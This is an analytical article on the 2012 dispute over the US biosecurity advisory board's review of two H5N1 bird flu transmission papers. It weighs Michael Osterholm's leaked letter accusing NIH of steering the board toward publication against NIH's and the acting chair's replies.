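# Michael Osterholm's 2012 dissent over the H5N1 bird flu papers at the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity

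## The two bird flu papers and the board's reversal, October 2011 to March 2012

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) is an outside panel that advises the US government on biological research open to misuse. In November 2011 it advised two scientific journals not to publish the full versions of two studies on bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. At a closed meeting on 29 and 30 March 2012, it reviewed revised versions and recommended publication. Two weeks later one of its members, the University of Minnesota public health researcher Michael Osterholm, wrote to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, and complained that the meeting's organizers had arranged it to produce that result. The letter leaked, and the dispute that followed was more about how the government runs its advisory panels than about the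 virus.

### The board and its place inside NIH

The board originated in the response to the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States and led to calls for limits on publishing research that terrorists could use. Scientific societies feared censorship and pushed instead for self-regulation, with help from an advisory board of scientists. The government agreed in 2004, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. The board advises on dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is legitimate biological research whose results someone could directly misuse to do serious, widespread harm. Its recommendations are not binding, and it could review a particular project only when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, asked it to. Paul Keim, a microbiologist at Northern Arizona University and the board's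 acting chair, said in January 2012 that it had received only six papers for review since its founding.

Under HHS's *Charter National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* (2012), which the department renewed a few days after the March meeting, the HHS secretary appoints up to 25 voting members and chooses the chair. The voting members may not be full-time federal employees, and they hold security clearances at Secret level or above. Federal departments can also send nonvoting officials. An NIH office manages the board, and an NIH employee approves or calls every meeting and prepares and approves every agenda.

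NIH had funded the two studies and also ran the office that organized the board's review of them. Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute responsible for the grants, was a non-voting member of the board. Several voting members depended on NIH money for their own research. One of them, the virologist Michael Imperiale, admitted that the risk of antagonizing his funder had crossed his mind, but said that he followed his conscience in the end. Fauci called the idea of revenge against members "preposterous". Both remarks come from the fullest account of the affair, a May 2012 article in Nature, one of the two journals waiting to publish the studies. Scientific American also ran the article, as *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. Because of NIH's role in the review, any complaint about the board's agenda was also a complaint about NIH, though the arrangement does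 not prove anything about how anyone behaved.

### What the two studies showed

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that seldom infects people and very rarely passes between them, but it is often fatal when it does infect someone. At a Senate hearing in April 2012, Fauci said the virus had killed people in nearly 60 percent of about 600 confirmed cases since 2003 (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Biological Security*, 2012). The true rate may be lower because the count leaves out infected people who never see a doctor, as *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) pointed out.

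Nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. In 2006 a panel convened by NIH listed the question as a research priority, and NIH then commissioned several projects. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, later said that it had looked hard at laboratory safety but that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface". Two of the projects produced the disputed papers. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted one to Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison submitted the other to Nature.

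Each team produced an altered virus that could travel through the air from one ferret to another. Flu researchers use ferrets because the infection in these animals resembles the human one in some respects. In a report reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the World Health Organization (WHO) cautioned that the experiments suggested such a change could happen in nature but did not estimate how likely it was. The same report described both studies as proofs of principle that were not designed to measure how deadly or contagious the viruses were. Much of the later argument was about those two properties.

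The two teams started with different viruses, which became an important difference between the papers. Kawaoka's team used a less virulent flu virus, whereas Fouchier's altered the wild H5N1 virus itself. Keim told the senators that biosafety practice favors Kawaoka's approach of studying a risky property in a weakened organism, so that an accident does less damage. He and Fauci both said that the two laboratories had met or exceeded the required safety standards, so the board's greater worry about Fouchier's paper did not reflect how carefully his laboratory worked.

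### The first review and the advice to redact

Ehrlich (2014), a retired Arizona judge who sat on the board, explains in *H5N1* that the White House's National Security Staff saw the manuscripts and took its concerns to HHS, which asked the board for advice. On 12 October 2011 the first copies went by courier to eight members, with instructions to protect the contents and destroy the copies after review. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined the review, along with some two dozen non-voting members and advisers. Over five and a half weeks they exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls.

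Some board members supported restriction reluctantly. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist, disliked withholding scientific information and thought it a slippery slope, until the data and expert analysis persuaded him that others could repeat the work too easily. Osterholm supported the research but repeatedly pointed out that publication cannot be undone.

On 21 November the board recommended that the journals publish the papers' conclusions but give the methods and key data only to approved readers. It had never recommended such a restriction before. HHS accepted the advice, and on 20 December NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) made it public. The statement described the advice as non-binding and said the government was working on a way to give people with a legitimate need secure access to the withheld information.

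Only part of this advice was unanimous, though later accounts often say all of it was. In *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim*, Keim (2012) said the board unanimously opposed full publication, then recommended redacted versions by a split vote. Holtcamp wrote that all the members voted for redaction, and at a public panel in February 2012 Osterholm also spoke of a unanimous vote. Keim's account is more exact, and it fits the members' January article in Science, in which they claimed unanimity only for the view that the journals should greatly limit what they printed. Since everyone had already rejected full publication, the members who voted against redaction presumably wanted even less in print, or nothing. If so, they started further from the board's March position than its recommendation of redaction suggests.

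The advice was hard to carry out because nobody had a system for deciding who could see the missing details and for getting the details to them. John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland, said that he and his colleagues had recognized the need for one about five years earlier and had told the board, to no effect. Keim said that working out the distribution was "not our job" and might fall to HHS. The editors of both journals held off a final decision while they waited for the government to explain how legitimate researchers would get the full papers, but it never managed to. Keim said afterward that redaction had been "universally panned" by the investigators, by the scientists who would not get the data and by a government that could not work out how to do it.

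### Geneva and the question of lethality

In January the flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this line of work to allow time for international discussion. The first meeting took place at WHO headquarters in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. Its 22 participants included Fouchier and Kawaoka, editors from the two journals, officials of the NIH institute that had funded the studies, several flu experts and Keim. WHO had asked them to find workable answers on access to the findings and handling of the viruses, and to leave the wider social and ethical questions for later.

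They agreed that nobody could set up a system of restricted access quickly, and the meeting's report called redaction "not viable" for these two papers. Most also favored publishing both in full, after a delay in which to explain the research to the public. Keim and Fauci did not support this, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). (CIDRAP News belongs to the center that Osterholm directs at Minnesota, so its coverage of the dispute is not independent of him.) Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told the same outlet that the outcome was predictable given how many scientists attended and how much WHO wanted to protect its fragile agreement on sharing flu viruses. He argued that how safe is safe enough is a question of values for society to settle, and that these experts had a stake in the answer.

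The Geneva meeting also changed how people understood Fouchier's virus. Many, including most of those at the meeting by Fauci's account, had believed that it spread easily between ferrets and killed the animals that caught it. CIDRAP News' *With new data, NSABB may revisit H5N1 studies* (2012) reported that Fouchier told a public panel on 29 February that ferrets infected through the air fell ill but did not die, and that his virus spread less well than the 2009 pandemic flu. Ferrets did die when given high doses directly into the airways. Fauci described the information from Geneva as a mixture of new data and old data better explained. NIH now wanted the authors to revise their papers and the board to review them again, so that its members would have, in his words, "the benefit of the same discussion".

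It is debatable how reassuring the clarification was. Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity center at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, observed at the Senate hearing that wild H5N1 also kills ferrets when it goes directly into the airways. Fouchier's virus had turned out milder than rumored, but nothing on the public record showed that it was milder than the natural virus it came from, which had an alarming death rate in people.

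### The meeting of 29 and 30 March

The board met at 7 a.m. in a sixth-floor conference room on the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland. About 60 administrators, government officials and non-voting members looked on as the voting members sat around a table. The voting members spent the first two hours silently reading the revised manuscripts, in which the authors explained more fully the benefits of the work and the safety measures they had taken.

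Presentations followed, and Fouchier faced more than two hours of questioning, which Keim described as intense. A third scientist, who collaborated with both teams, spoke about using the findings to monitor wild viruses for dangerous changes. The members also heard the views of the Dutch and Japanese governments and received unpublished data on the spread of the virus in the field. Keim estimated that they had about six hours for all their witnesses, and he called the event a fact-finding exercise, not designed as a debate between two sides. Osterholm later objected to the selection of speakers and the classified briefing, among other things.

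Officials from the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterterrorism Center gave that briefing. Keim could not disclose its contents, but he told the Senate committee that many members came away with the impression that full publication would not appreciably raise the risk of misuse, and that withholding the papers would very probably have bad political consequences abroad. The November advice had been based entirely on fear of misuse. If the intelligence agencies saw little extra risk in publication, the board no longer had much reason to restrict the papers. Keim said the briefing greatly affected members' decisions.

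Francis Collins, the director of NIH, then told the board that export-control rules and the freedom-of-information laws of other countries made it impossible to quickly set up a system for selective release of the redacted details. The Dutch government had already invoked European export-control law over the manuscripts. Collins also warned that such a system could endanger the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, a 2011 agreement under which countries share flu virus samples and the resulting benefits. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, were likely to see redaction as rich countries keeping information from them. Kenneth Berns, a microbiologist on the board, told Holtcamp more bluntly that there was no good international channel for passing on the details and that no agency was willing to do it.

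This changed what the members were voting on. HHS had asked them whether the journals should communicate the findings "and if so, to what extent", which left partial publication open. By the time they voted, they understood that they could choose only between publishing Fouchier's paper in full and not publishing it at all. The government had promised in December to work on the obstacle that ruled out an option in between. Keim and several colleagues said afterward that they would still have preferred controlled access. The vote therefore doesn't show how many members thought full publication was the best course, only how many thought it was better than suppression.

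A new federal policy on DURC also came out during the meeting, at the end of the first day by Ehrlich's account. It required agencies to search the research they fund for work on 15 listed pathogens and toxins, including highly pathogenic bird flu, that might yield any of seven kinds of dangerous result. For each such project, the agency had to weigh the risks and draw up a plan to reduce them. If no plan was good enough, it could ask the researchers for voluntary redaction, classify the work, or refuse or end the funding. The policy included redaction even though government officials told the board at the same meeting that redaction could not work, or at least not soon. Keim counted the policy among the things that influenced the board. It came too late to affect the two finished manuscripts, but it probably made publication easier to accept, because someone was now supposed to examine the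 next such experiment before it began.

### The votes and the majority's reasons

All eighteen voting members supported full publication of the Kawaoka paper. They voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the Fouchier paper, with conditions. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) says that the journal should publish the paper's data, methods and conclusions, "but not as currently written". The authors had to make scientific clarifications and leave out certain further information that would have made misuse easier. The board's first public statement, on the day of the vote, did not mention these conditions. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) reported that they became known two weeks later, when the fuller findings came out.

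The board began its findings with its general rule, which favors open publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk to the public, or unless the possible harm is so great that no benefit could justify it. The majority concluded that neither exception applied to the revised papers. It judged them "not immediately enabling" because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. It also thought the research might help health agencies monitor wild viruses, judge which were dangerous and choose strains for vaccines. The unpublished field data had made this use look more plausible than it had in the autumn. The majority feared that other countries would see the United States as holding back information of value to public health, and would cooperate less in preparing for a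 pandemic. It also noted that both teams had worked under rigorous safety conditions.

The six dissenters read the same manuscript as the majority, but they thought that Fouchier's altered virus appeared to be as dangerous as the wild strain it came from and that the paper would therefore enable misuse in the near term. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted no, said that he had seen no new data to convince him otherwise. The dissenters also doubted the benefits, since viruses in nature might evolve differently and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a fast-spreading strain in time. The evidence could not settle these factual disagreements. Keim told the senators that the experiments had used relatively few ferrets and that some of the data were less than definitive. He said that even the 12 who voted for publication were uneasy about how dangerous the virus was.

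The majority and minority did agree that the government urgently needed a way to share sensitive findings with selected readers. The lack of one had just decided the board's vote. The board urged the government to create one, as it expected further results "in the very near future" that should not be shared widely. On 19 April, NIH director Francis Collins announced that he and the HHS secretary accepted the advice to publish (Collins 2012, *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins*). By then Osterholm's letter was already public.

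## Osterholm's letter of 12 April 2012 and its leak

Osterholm is an epidemiologist, and in April 2012 his term on the board was nearly over. He directed an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota and one of five centers of excellence in influenza research that were supported by NIH, the agency he was complaining to. In the letter, he cited the second post to show that he knew the views of senior flu researchers who did not do experiments like Fouchier's. The blog Pandemic Information News reproduced this passage in *Osterholm's Letter to the National Institute of Health* (2012). He had also worked on biosecurity issues for HHS for 20 years, according to Maher's Nature news report, *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*.

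Osterholm addressed the letter to Amy Patterson, NIH's associate director for science policy, through whom the board reported to the government. He sent copies to the other board members and the NIH staff who supported them. Most of these people had attended or helped arrange the March meeting. He said he spoke only for himself, but he organized his points partly around a draft of the board's findings dated 11 April, which was not yet public. A Canadian Press story that Pandemic Information News (2012) reposted compared the letter to a minority report.

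Osterholm had voted for publishing the Kawaoka paper in full and against publishing Fouchier's in full, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). He therefore agreed with half of the outcome he said the organizers had arranged. The article disclosed that Osterholm's center publishes CIDRAP News. Other outlets quoted many of the same passages, so the connection casts little doubt on what he wrote, though it may have affected which of his points the article gave the most space.

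### The main charge and its limits

Osterholm wrote that the meeting's agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He blamed the staff of NIH's Office of Biotechnology Activities, which managed the board, "and other U.S. government officials". *Controversy Over H5N1 Flu Continues*, a commentary on the medical news site MDedge, quotes the sentence with both groups. CIDRAP News printed it without the second, which makes the accusation look narrower than it was. Osterholm also said the board had received a "one-sided" picture of the risks and benefits of publication. He supported this with complaints about speakers with a stake in the decision, absent experts and a poor security briefing.

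Osterholm wrote that he saw "a bias toward finding a solution", which he thought had less to do with weighing risks and benefits than with "how to get us out of this difficult situation". He added that he was not accusing the government of a "sinister motive". He was not asking anyone to stop the experiments, and he told Maher that he had supported this kind of research and still did.

These statements are hard to reconcile. If officials designed a meeting to produce a result, they presumably wanted that result and chose the speakers to get it. A bias toward ending an awkward situation could have skewed the meeting without any such plan. Officials in a hurry could have invited the people who knew the two papers best, thought the list reasonable and paid little attention to how many of them favored publication. The board would have heard a one-sided case either way, but officials would have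 meant to mislead it only if they had planned the result.

The two accusations also need different evidence. Osterholm could show bias just by comparing the list of speakers with the questions the board had to answer, and most of his letter does this. To show deliberate steering, he would have needed some sign of intent, such as a message in which an official turned down a speaker because of that person's views. The closest he came was his statement that he had tried to get other flu researchers into the meeting and that the organizers had not invited them. NIH disputed this, and he did not say that anyone had rejected them for their opinions.

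The milder reading fits the circumstances well. By March the government had advice that it could not carry out. "The United States funded this research and then wanted to censor it," David Fidler, who teaches international law at Indiana University, said in the Nature article that Scientific American reprinted. He thought it looked dysfunctional. Full publication would end the disagreement with the Geneva group and remove the need for a system to distribute the missing details. Officials could have leaned toward it without planning to fix the vote, but the same pressures would also have given them a motive to fix it, so the circumstances don't rule out the other reading.

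Patterson denied the stronger accusation in a reply dated 25 April, which CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012) quoted. She said that officials were "naturally very interested" in what the board would recommend but that "there was no 'right answer'" toward which they had tried to steer it. Her denial of intent does not rule out bias, because an official who had leaned toward publication without noticing could honestly have written the same thing. The meeting's balance depends on who spoke and what they left out, and Patterson defended the agenda on those points too.

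### The next manuscript

At the March meeting, Fouchier told the board about a further result on the spread of H5N1 between mammals that was not in his manuscript. Osterholm also wrote that this work, which NIH might have funded, "surely must be considered as a candidate for the next manuscript" to come before the board. He asked what scientific and policy issues would be different when it arrived.

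Osterholm thought the board had only "kicked the can down the road", and he had good reason to expect the same problem again. The practical and diplomatic obstacles to redaction were not specific to Fouchier's current paper, so they would probably remain when a more worrying paper came along. The board would again have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing, this time with a precedent for publishing. If redaction was a problem for international agreements now, he wrote, the next paper would be "the straw that breaks the camel's back". He wondered whether the board would "ever find a bright line for redacting publication".

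Osterholm called the expected paper an "incrementally changed manuscript". Such changes raise another difficulty, because a board that compares each new paper with what is already in print may find every time that the addition is small. It could then approve a series of papers without deciding whether it would have approved the final result if that had come first.

The board wanted Fouchier to leave some new data out of his paper, which sounded to CIDRAP News like the data that Osterholm's letter had mentioned. If that is right, the board saw danger in the next result even though it backed publication of the current manuscript, which partly answers Osterholm's question about a bright line. But keeping a result out of one paper does not settle what to do when Fouchier submits it in another, and the findings said only that "additional considerations regarding communication would be necessary".

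Patterson wrote that Osterholm was "conflating the board's very specific tasking" on two manuscripts with a larger issue that needed international discussion, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She listed what the government and the board were doing about the larger issue, including continued work on a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who needed them.

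Patterson was right about the formal task. HHS had convened the board "to review the newly revised manuscripts" (NSABB, 2012), not to write a general policy. But the larger issue included the lack of a system for limited distribution, so Osterholm could accept her description and still object that an unsolved policy problem had decided the vote on a particular paper.

Keim was closer to Osterholm on this point. On 26 April, the day after the date on Patterson's reply, he told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the board expected to see such experiments again and that "these issues are not fully settled". He repeated Osterholm's phrase about the can, crediting it to "one Board member". Inglesby told the same hearing that the next case would come up relatively soon unless something changed.

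Keim hoped the new federal policy on dual-use research of concern would catch such work long before anyone wrote it up. But Fouchier already had his further result, so a review at the planning stage would come too late for it.

### The leak and the reactions

The letter stayed private for about a day. By Friday 13 April the news departments of Science and Nature had it, and Science published it with a story on its news site, ScienceInsider. Maher wrote that Nature's copy came from an anonymous source and that Osterholm had not made the letter public. MDedge, citing Nature's reporting, wrote that Osterholm said he was not the source. The whole board and its staff had received copies, so many other people could have passed it on.

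Osterholm did little to publicize the letter afterward. He told several reporters that it spoke for itself. He also told Maher that such a review should rest on an expert analysis of risks and benefits and involve disinterested experts from several fields.

The leak also made public the existence of a further result from Fouchier, which had been discussed in a closed meeting. Osterholm had described the result to colleagues, most of whom had presumably heard about it from Fouchier. According to the story reposted by Pandemic Information News, Fouchier would not comment on the letter and pointed out that Dutch export-control law barred him from talking publicly about his work on the spread of H5N1.

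Two of the other members who had voted against Fouchier's paper shared some of Osterholm's concerns. Ehrlich told ScienceInsider that the letter "thoughtfully presents very valid points" which deserved serious discussion, CIDRAP News reported. Relman said in the article reprinted by Scientific American that the process had felt unbalanced and that "questions should be asked about the manner and process" of the reassessment. Both had voted in the minority with Osterholm, so their support is weaker evidence than the same criticism from a member of the majority would have been. Relman also complained that, regardless of the balance of speakers, he had not had enough time to assess some of the new data, which had not yet gone through peer review.

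Keim took the letter as constructive criticism meant for use inside the board. He told the senators that the members valued dissent and that many of Osterholm's points were worth examining carefully. He regretted the leak because the public argument that followed had made a constructive conversation harder. Ehrlich made a broader complaint in 2014, writing that the secrecy of the review had led to misunderstandings, leaks and reporting errors. These hurt the board's credibility, she wrote, and its members could not respond without breaking their promise of confidentiality.

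This is partly right, but the leak also gave outsiders a participant's criticism of a meeting they could not attend. Without the leak, Senator Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the April hearing, might never have questioned Keim and Fauci about how NIH had planned the meeting. The letter does not seem to have delayed publication. The government accepted the board's advice a week after Osterholm wrote, and Nature published the Kawaoka paper at the start of May.

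Lieberman made a stronger accusation than Osterholm had. In his opening statement he said that, according to the letter, the board had "deliberately ignored the voice of scientists" who thought publication dangerous. In the passages that the press quoted, Osterholm wrote that certain researchers' voices were "notably absent" and that the organizers had not invited them. He was blaming the officials who planned the meeting, but Lieberman's summary blamed the board, even though the board had not heard from those researchers. The word "deliberately" is also hard to reconcile with Osterholm's statement that he saw no sinister motive. Lieberman also quoted the passage about a bias toward finding a solution, which supports the milder reading, and he put the whole letter into the hearing record.

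He called it "a serious charge" and asked the witnesses to respond. Fauci said he disagreed with many things in the letter and that NIH had answered it point by point. Another member of Congress, the Wisconsin Republican Jim Sensenbrenner, wrote to NIH and the White House asking how they had reached their decisions about the research.

NIH at first refused to give journalists a copy of Patterson's reply, but released it on 4 May after sharing it with Congress, CityNews reported. By then Osterholm's side of the argument had been public for three weeks. Patterson wrote that she respected his opinions but believed some of them rested partly on "a misunderstanding of the facts", according to a summary of the press coverage by KFF, a health policy nonprofit.

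## The charges against the meeting and the answers from NIH and Paul Keim

Patterson's long reply to Osterholm on NIH's behalf is dated 25 April 2012. At the Senate hearing the next morning, Keim and Fauci took questions about Osterholm's letter, and Fauci offered the senators a copy of Patterson's reply. NIH did not release the reply to journalists until 4 May, when an official told CIDRAP News that the agency was now giving it out on request because the hearing had covered its general content and the committee had since received it. Osterholm declined to comment on it, so several of Patterson's factual claims went unanswered.

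Patterson defended the meeting on nearly every point. Keim accepted some of Osterholm's facts but denied that they had undermined the board's work. His concessions matter because, as acting chair, he had his own reasons to defend the outcome. He would not tell Nature, whose article Scientific American reprinted, how he had voted on the Fouchier paper.

### Speakers with a stake in the outcome

Osterholm complained that the experts who addressed the technical questions did the same type of research as Fouchier and Kawaoka, so the board's advice would affect their work too. Keim agreed that the witness list was biased. "I think that is true," he told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. The main speakers were Fouchier and Kawaoka, who wanted their work published in prestigious journals. The third scientist collaborated with both teams, and Keim accepted that such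 a person might see the benefits far more clearly than the risks.

Patterson wrote that officials had designed the agenda to produce only "a rigorous scientific discussion of the manuscripts" and their possible misuse. She said the board was there to consider revised papers and new data, and she thought Osterholm had misunderstood this and written as if it were reconsidering its advice on the originals. NIH had invited other flu experts to inform the discussion and present epidemiological information from the Geneva meeting.

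The two revised papers' authors were the obvious people to explain them to the board, but a much less obvious choice to speak about the risks of communicating the results. According to NSABB's findings, HHS had also asked the board to weigh those risks and the benefits.

Patterson's best point was that if Osterholm thought the list of speakers was lopsided, he could have said so while there was still time to change it. Her office had sent the draft agenda to the members on 21 March, eight days before the meeting, and she and her staff "did not find any feedback from you" when they searched their email. Fauci similarly told the senators that a member who has an issue with something should bring it up. The circulation of the draft also makes a hidden plan less likely, since officials showed the agenda in advance to the people best placed to object. But sharing the draft didn't make the list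 more balanced, and Keim, who had presumably received it too, thought afterward that the list was unbalanced.

Keim was not much troubled by this. He told the committee that scientists routinely examine other people's work critically and that the members had plenty of opportunity to ask the authors hard questions. He also said they could not hear "every witness in the world" in six hours.

This defense works for the claims the speakers made. A scientist can discount an author's enthusiasm or ask for better data, but will find it harder to notice what several speakers with a stake in the outcome have all left out. Hearing from one or two skeptical flu researchers would have helped the board notice such omissions, and it would not have taken long.

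Keim did want disinterested experts, people with the relevant knowledge but no personal or professional stake, to play a larger part in such decisions. He criticized the new federal policy on DURC because it did not require review by disinterested parties, according to the Nature article reprinted in Scientific American. Osterholm had drawn much the same lesson from the March meeting, but the two seem to have differed over where disinterested people were needed. Keim accepted biased witnesses as long as the people judging them had no stake, while Osterholm wanted the technical advice itself to come from disinterested people.

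### The experts who were not there

According to the extracts in Pandemic Information News, Osterholm wrote that an important group of senior flu researchers who did not do this kind of experiment had gone unheard. "I personally tried to have their voices represented at the meeting," he wrote. He quoted one of them, an unnamed flu virologist who thought some outspoken colleagues were understating how much full publication would add to the risk. The virologist also worried about "a rush to judgment for full publication" among flu researchers.

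The same virologist claimed to be agnostic about the best policy and saw valid scientific and public health reasons for the research. Such a person would have been a useful witness, because the members could not have dismissed them as an opponent of the work. Osterholm said many flu researchers around the world agreed with the statement, but he chose the quotation and gave no count, so it is hard to tell how common the view was.

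Maher reported that Osterholm said he had recommended several disinterested scientists for the meeting, but Patterson replied that NIH had received no suggestions from him about whom to invite. Fauci also told the senators that "we did not get any indication" from Osterholm of people he wanted to see there.

Both sides could be accurately describing what they remember. Osterholm might have raised the matter in conversation, or with an official who did not pass it on, in which case Patterson would not have found it when she searched her email for comments on the agenda. This is only a guess, and no message or list of names has surfaced that would settle the conflict between the two accounts.

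If Osterholm never gave anyone these researchers' names, he deserves some of the blame for their absence, and his complaint that they "were not invited" is unfair to the staff. This matters less to whether the meeting was balanced, because NIH prepared the agenda, and its staff did not need a board member to tell them that a panel weighing a risk should hear from an expert who took the risk seriously.

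Patterson also pointed out that Osterholm had himself presented some of the views he called missing. The members heard these views from a colleague who was about to vote. They could ask Fouchier technical questions, but not the virologists whose opinions Osterholm was passing on.

### How easily others could repeat the work

The board's fear of misuse depended partly on how much skill and equipment someone would need to repeat the experiments from the published papers. Osterholm objected that no disinterested expert had reviewed this question for the members. Patterson answered that the members were themselves subject matter experts, chosen for their ability to give the government impartial advice. She wrote that they had discussed at length whether the papers were "immediately and directly enabling" for someone with bad intentions, and that most had decided the papers were not.

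Keim described the board's expertise a little differently, telling the committee that it included infectious disease researchers but stood "outside the small influenza research community", which he considered one of its strengths. It probably was a strength when the members had to judge what flu researchers told them. But it also made them more dependent on flu researchers for the technical facts. The ones who spoke at the meeting had a stake in the outcome, so the board may still have needed an impartial specialist to advise it.

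The majority also did not quite answer Osterholm's question, which was how hard the work would be to repeat. In its March findings, it called the papers "not immediately enabling" because of the properties of the altered viruses, which is a judgment about what a person would have after repeating the work. The ease of repeating it had helped persuade Arturo Casadevall, a reluctant member, to support redaction in November, and the majority did not argue in March that the work had turned out to be harder to repeat than the board had thought.

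Kathleen Vogel of Cornell University, who studied the affair, criticized the board's assessment on other grounds in a February 2014 International Security policy brief, *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science*. She argued that the board could not assess how much the results had depended on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by working in a laboratory and that a reader of the papers would lack. The board read the manuscripts and spoke to Fouchier and Kawaoka, she wrote, but it did not visit their laboratories or interview at length the staff who had done the experiments over several years.

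Vogel's criticism supports Osterholm's view that the board needed a better technical review, but not necessarily his vote. If unwritten skill matters a lot, a paper alone helps an attacker less than Osterholm feared, and an independent review might have made the members more comfortable with publication.

### Benefits for surveillance

Osterholm also challenged the majority's hope that the research would help agencies monitor wild viruses. He wrote that no one "on the front lines of H5N1 animal surveillance and control" had presented to the board, and complained that people who did no such work in the affected countries had made "very general and unsubstantiated statements" about the benefits. He had asked officials at the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Organization for Animal Health, neither of which had sent an expert. Their general response was that the data would not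 fundamentally change practice in most countries where H5N1 was established, unless those countries also got major new resources and their governments committed to surveillance.

Patterson replied that a US Department of Agriculture official and WHO's assistant director-general for health security had both been at the meeting. She did not name the WHO official, but CIDRAP News noted that Keiji Fukuda held that post. So the board had people in the room who knew about surveillance, but that does not mean it heard from someone who tested poultry in Indonesia or Egypt. WHO had also just hosted the Geneva meeting at which most participants favored full publication. The scientist who collaborated with both teams gave the presentation on using the results for surveillance.

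Osterholm's doubts had outside support. Inglesby (2012), in *Testimony of Tom Inglesby, MD*, examined how a surveillance system would use the new information. It would need genetic data, but laboratories sequenced samples from only a tiny fraction of infections. Out of millions of infections in birds, people and other animals, a leading databank had received just 2,934 sequences of the relevant gene in eight years. Half of the Asian and African countries that had sent in any samples had sent ten or fewer over that period. The sequences could then take months or years to be analyzed or published. If officials did find one of the laboratory's changes in a flock, they would kill all the birds, as they already did with any infected flock.

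Inglesby opposed publishing the Fouchier paper, so he was not neutral either. But he cited more than a dozen flu scientists who had told Nature in January that surveillance systems were poorly equipped to detect such changes. Nature was waiting to publish the Kawaoka paper and had no obvious reason to play down the value of the research.

Fauci disagreed with him about the standard, telling the committee that NIH would not do much research if it looked only at short-term benefits, because useful knowledge builds up gradually. Inglesby accepted this for basic science in general but replied that many supporters of these experiments had been promising urgent practical benefits, for which he had seen no compelling case. He thought this research was a rare exception that needed a stronger justification than a deeper understanding of biology.

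In one passage of its findings, the majority wrote that the data "may" improve surveillance and that scientists still had to validate the idea, but in another it wrote that the information "will help public health officials prepare for influenza outbreaks" in the regions where the virus was established. The cautious claim is easy to defend, but the confident one needed evidence from people who ran surveillance in those regions. The minority feared that too much attention to the laboratory's results could distract those people from more important changes in wild viruses.

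Osterholm also complained that the board had seen no data on whether the findings would help anyone develop vaccines or antiviral drugs. Inglesby testified that companies could make an H5N1 vaccine without testing it against the altered viruses, since they would match it to whatever strain caused a pandemic.

### The classified briefing

Osterholm called the security briefing "one of the most incomplete and, dare I say, useless" he had ever heard. According to CIDRAP News, the gaps he had in mind included the danger that rogue or irresponsible researchers would repeat the experiments without proper precautions, and the possibility that extremists would use such a virus against livestock farming.

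Patterson said she was not free to discuss the contents of the briefing. She wrote that the briefers came from several agencies and had answered questions thoughtfully. Many members, she wrote, had told her they found the session "thorough and helpful". Fauci said he had "a great deal of trust" in the director of national intelligence to tell the board what it needed to know.

Keim told the committee that most of the board's members were academic scientists and "pretty much had to take this assessment on faith". They could not examine the data or the assumptions behind it. The briefers spoke at the Secret level, and the members then learned that the supporting information had a higher classification. Keim thought the board was "perhaps a little bit naive" in this setting. He found Osterholm's criticism hard to evaluate and suspected that summary briefings of this kind might be unavoidable.

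These answers are compatible. A confident summary from people with access to secret information can seem very helpful to a listener who cannot check it, so Patterson's report that the members were satisfied is weak evidence of whether the assessment was right. Osterholm, who had worked on biosecurity for HHS for two decades, may have had more briefings to compare it with than most of his colleagues. The agencies may still have been correct that publication added little to the risk of terrorism, but that conclusion would not have covered the risk from a careless researcher with no hostile intent.

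Osterholm's complaint about the briefing is the most serious of his complaints about the evidence, because Keim said the briefing greatly affected how members voted. Members could read the manuscripts of the Fouchier paper and question an author, but for the briefing they had to rely on what the agencies told them.

Another reason for caution is that, according to Vogel in International Security, the intelligence units responsible for assessing threats from the life sciences did not have access to the two manuscripts or the board's deliberations during the controversy. The intelligence agencies as a whole became involved only after the board had made its first recommendations. Vogel partly blamed the board, which controlled access to the critical information. If the briefers in March depended on those units, they were assessing papers that their own specialists had not read, while the board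 deferred to them as the specialists. Vogel also found that intelligence analysts, for their part, had doubts about the board's expertise.

### The risk of an accident

Osterholm also brought up the return of the H1N1 flu virus in 1977, after an absence of 20 years. Inglesby told the senators that the resulting "mini-pandemic" had probably begun with an escape from a laboratory. He also cited at least three incidents after the SARS outbreak of 2003 in which researchers in high-security laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China accidentally infected themselves with the SARS virus. In at least one of them, the infection passed through a chain of other people. Inglesby said that such escapes are rare and that an infected laboratory worker usually infects nobody else, but he was worried about the H5N1 virus because the experiments were meant to make it spread.

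Patterson replied that the board had considered the 1977 case, because Osterholm himself had presented it at the meeting. The members therefore did hear about it, but this is an odd defense of the agenda, since they heard about the precedent from one of their own and not from a speaker the organizers had invited.

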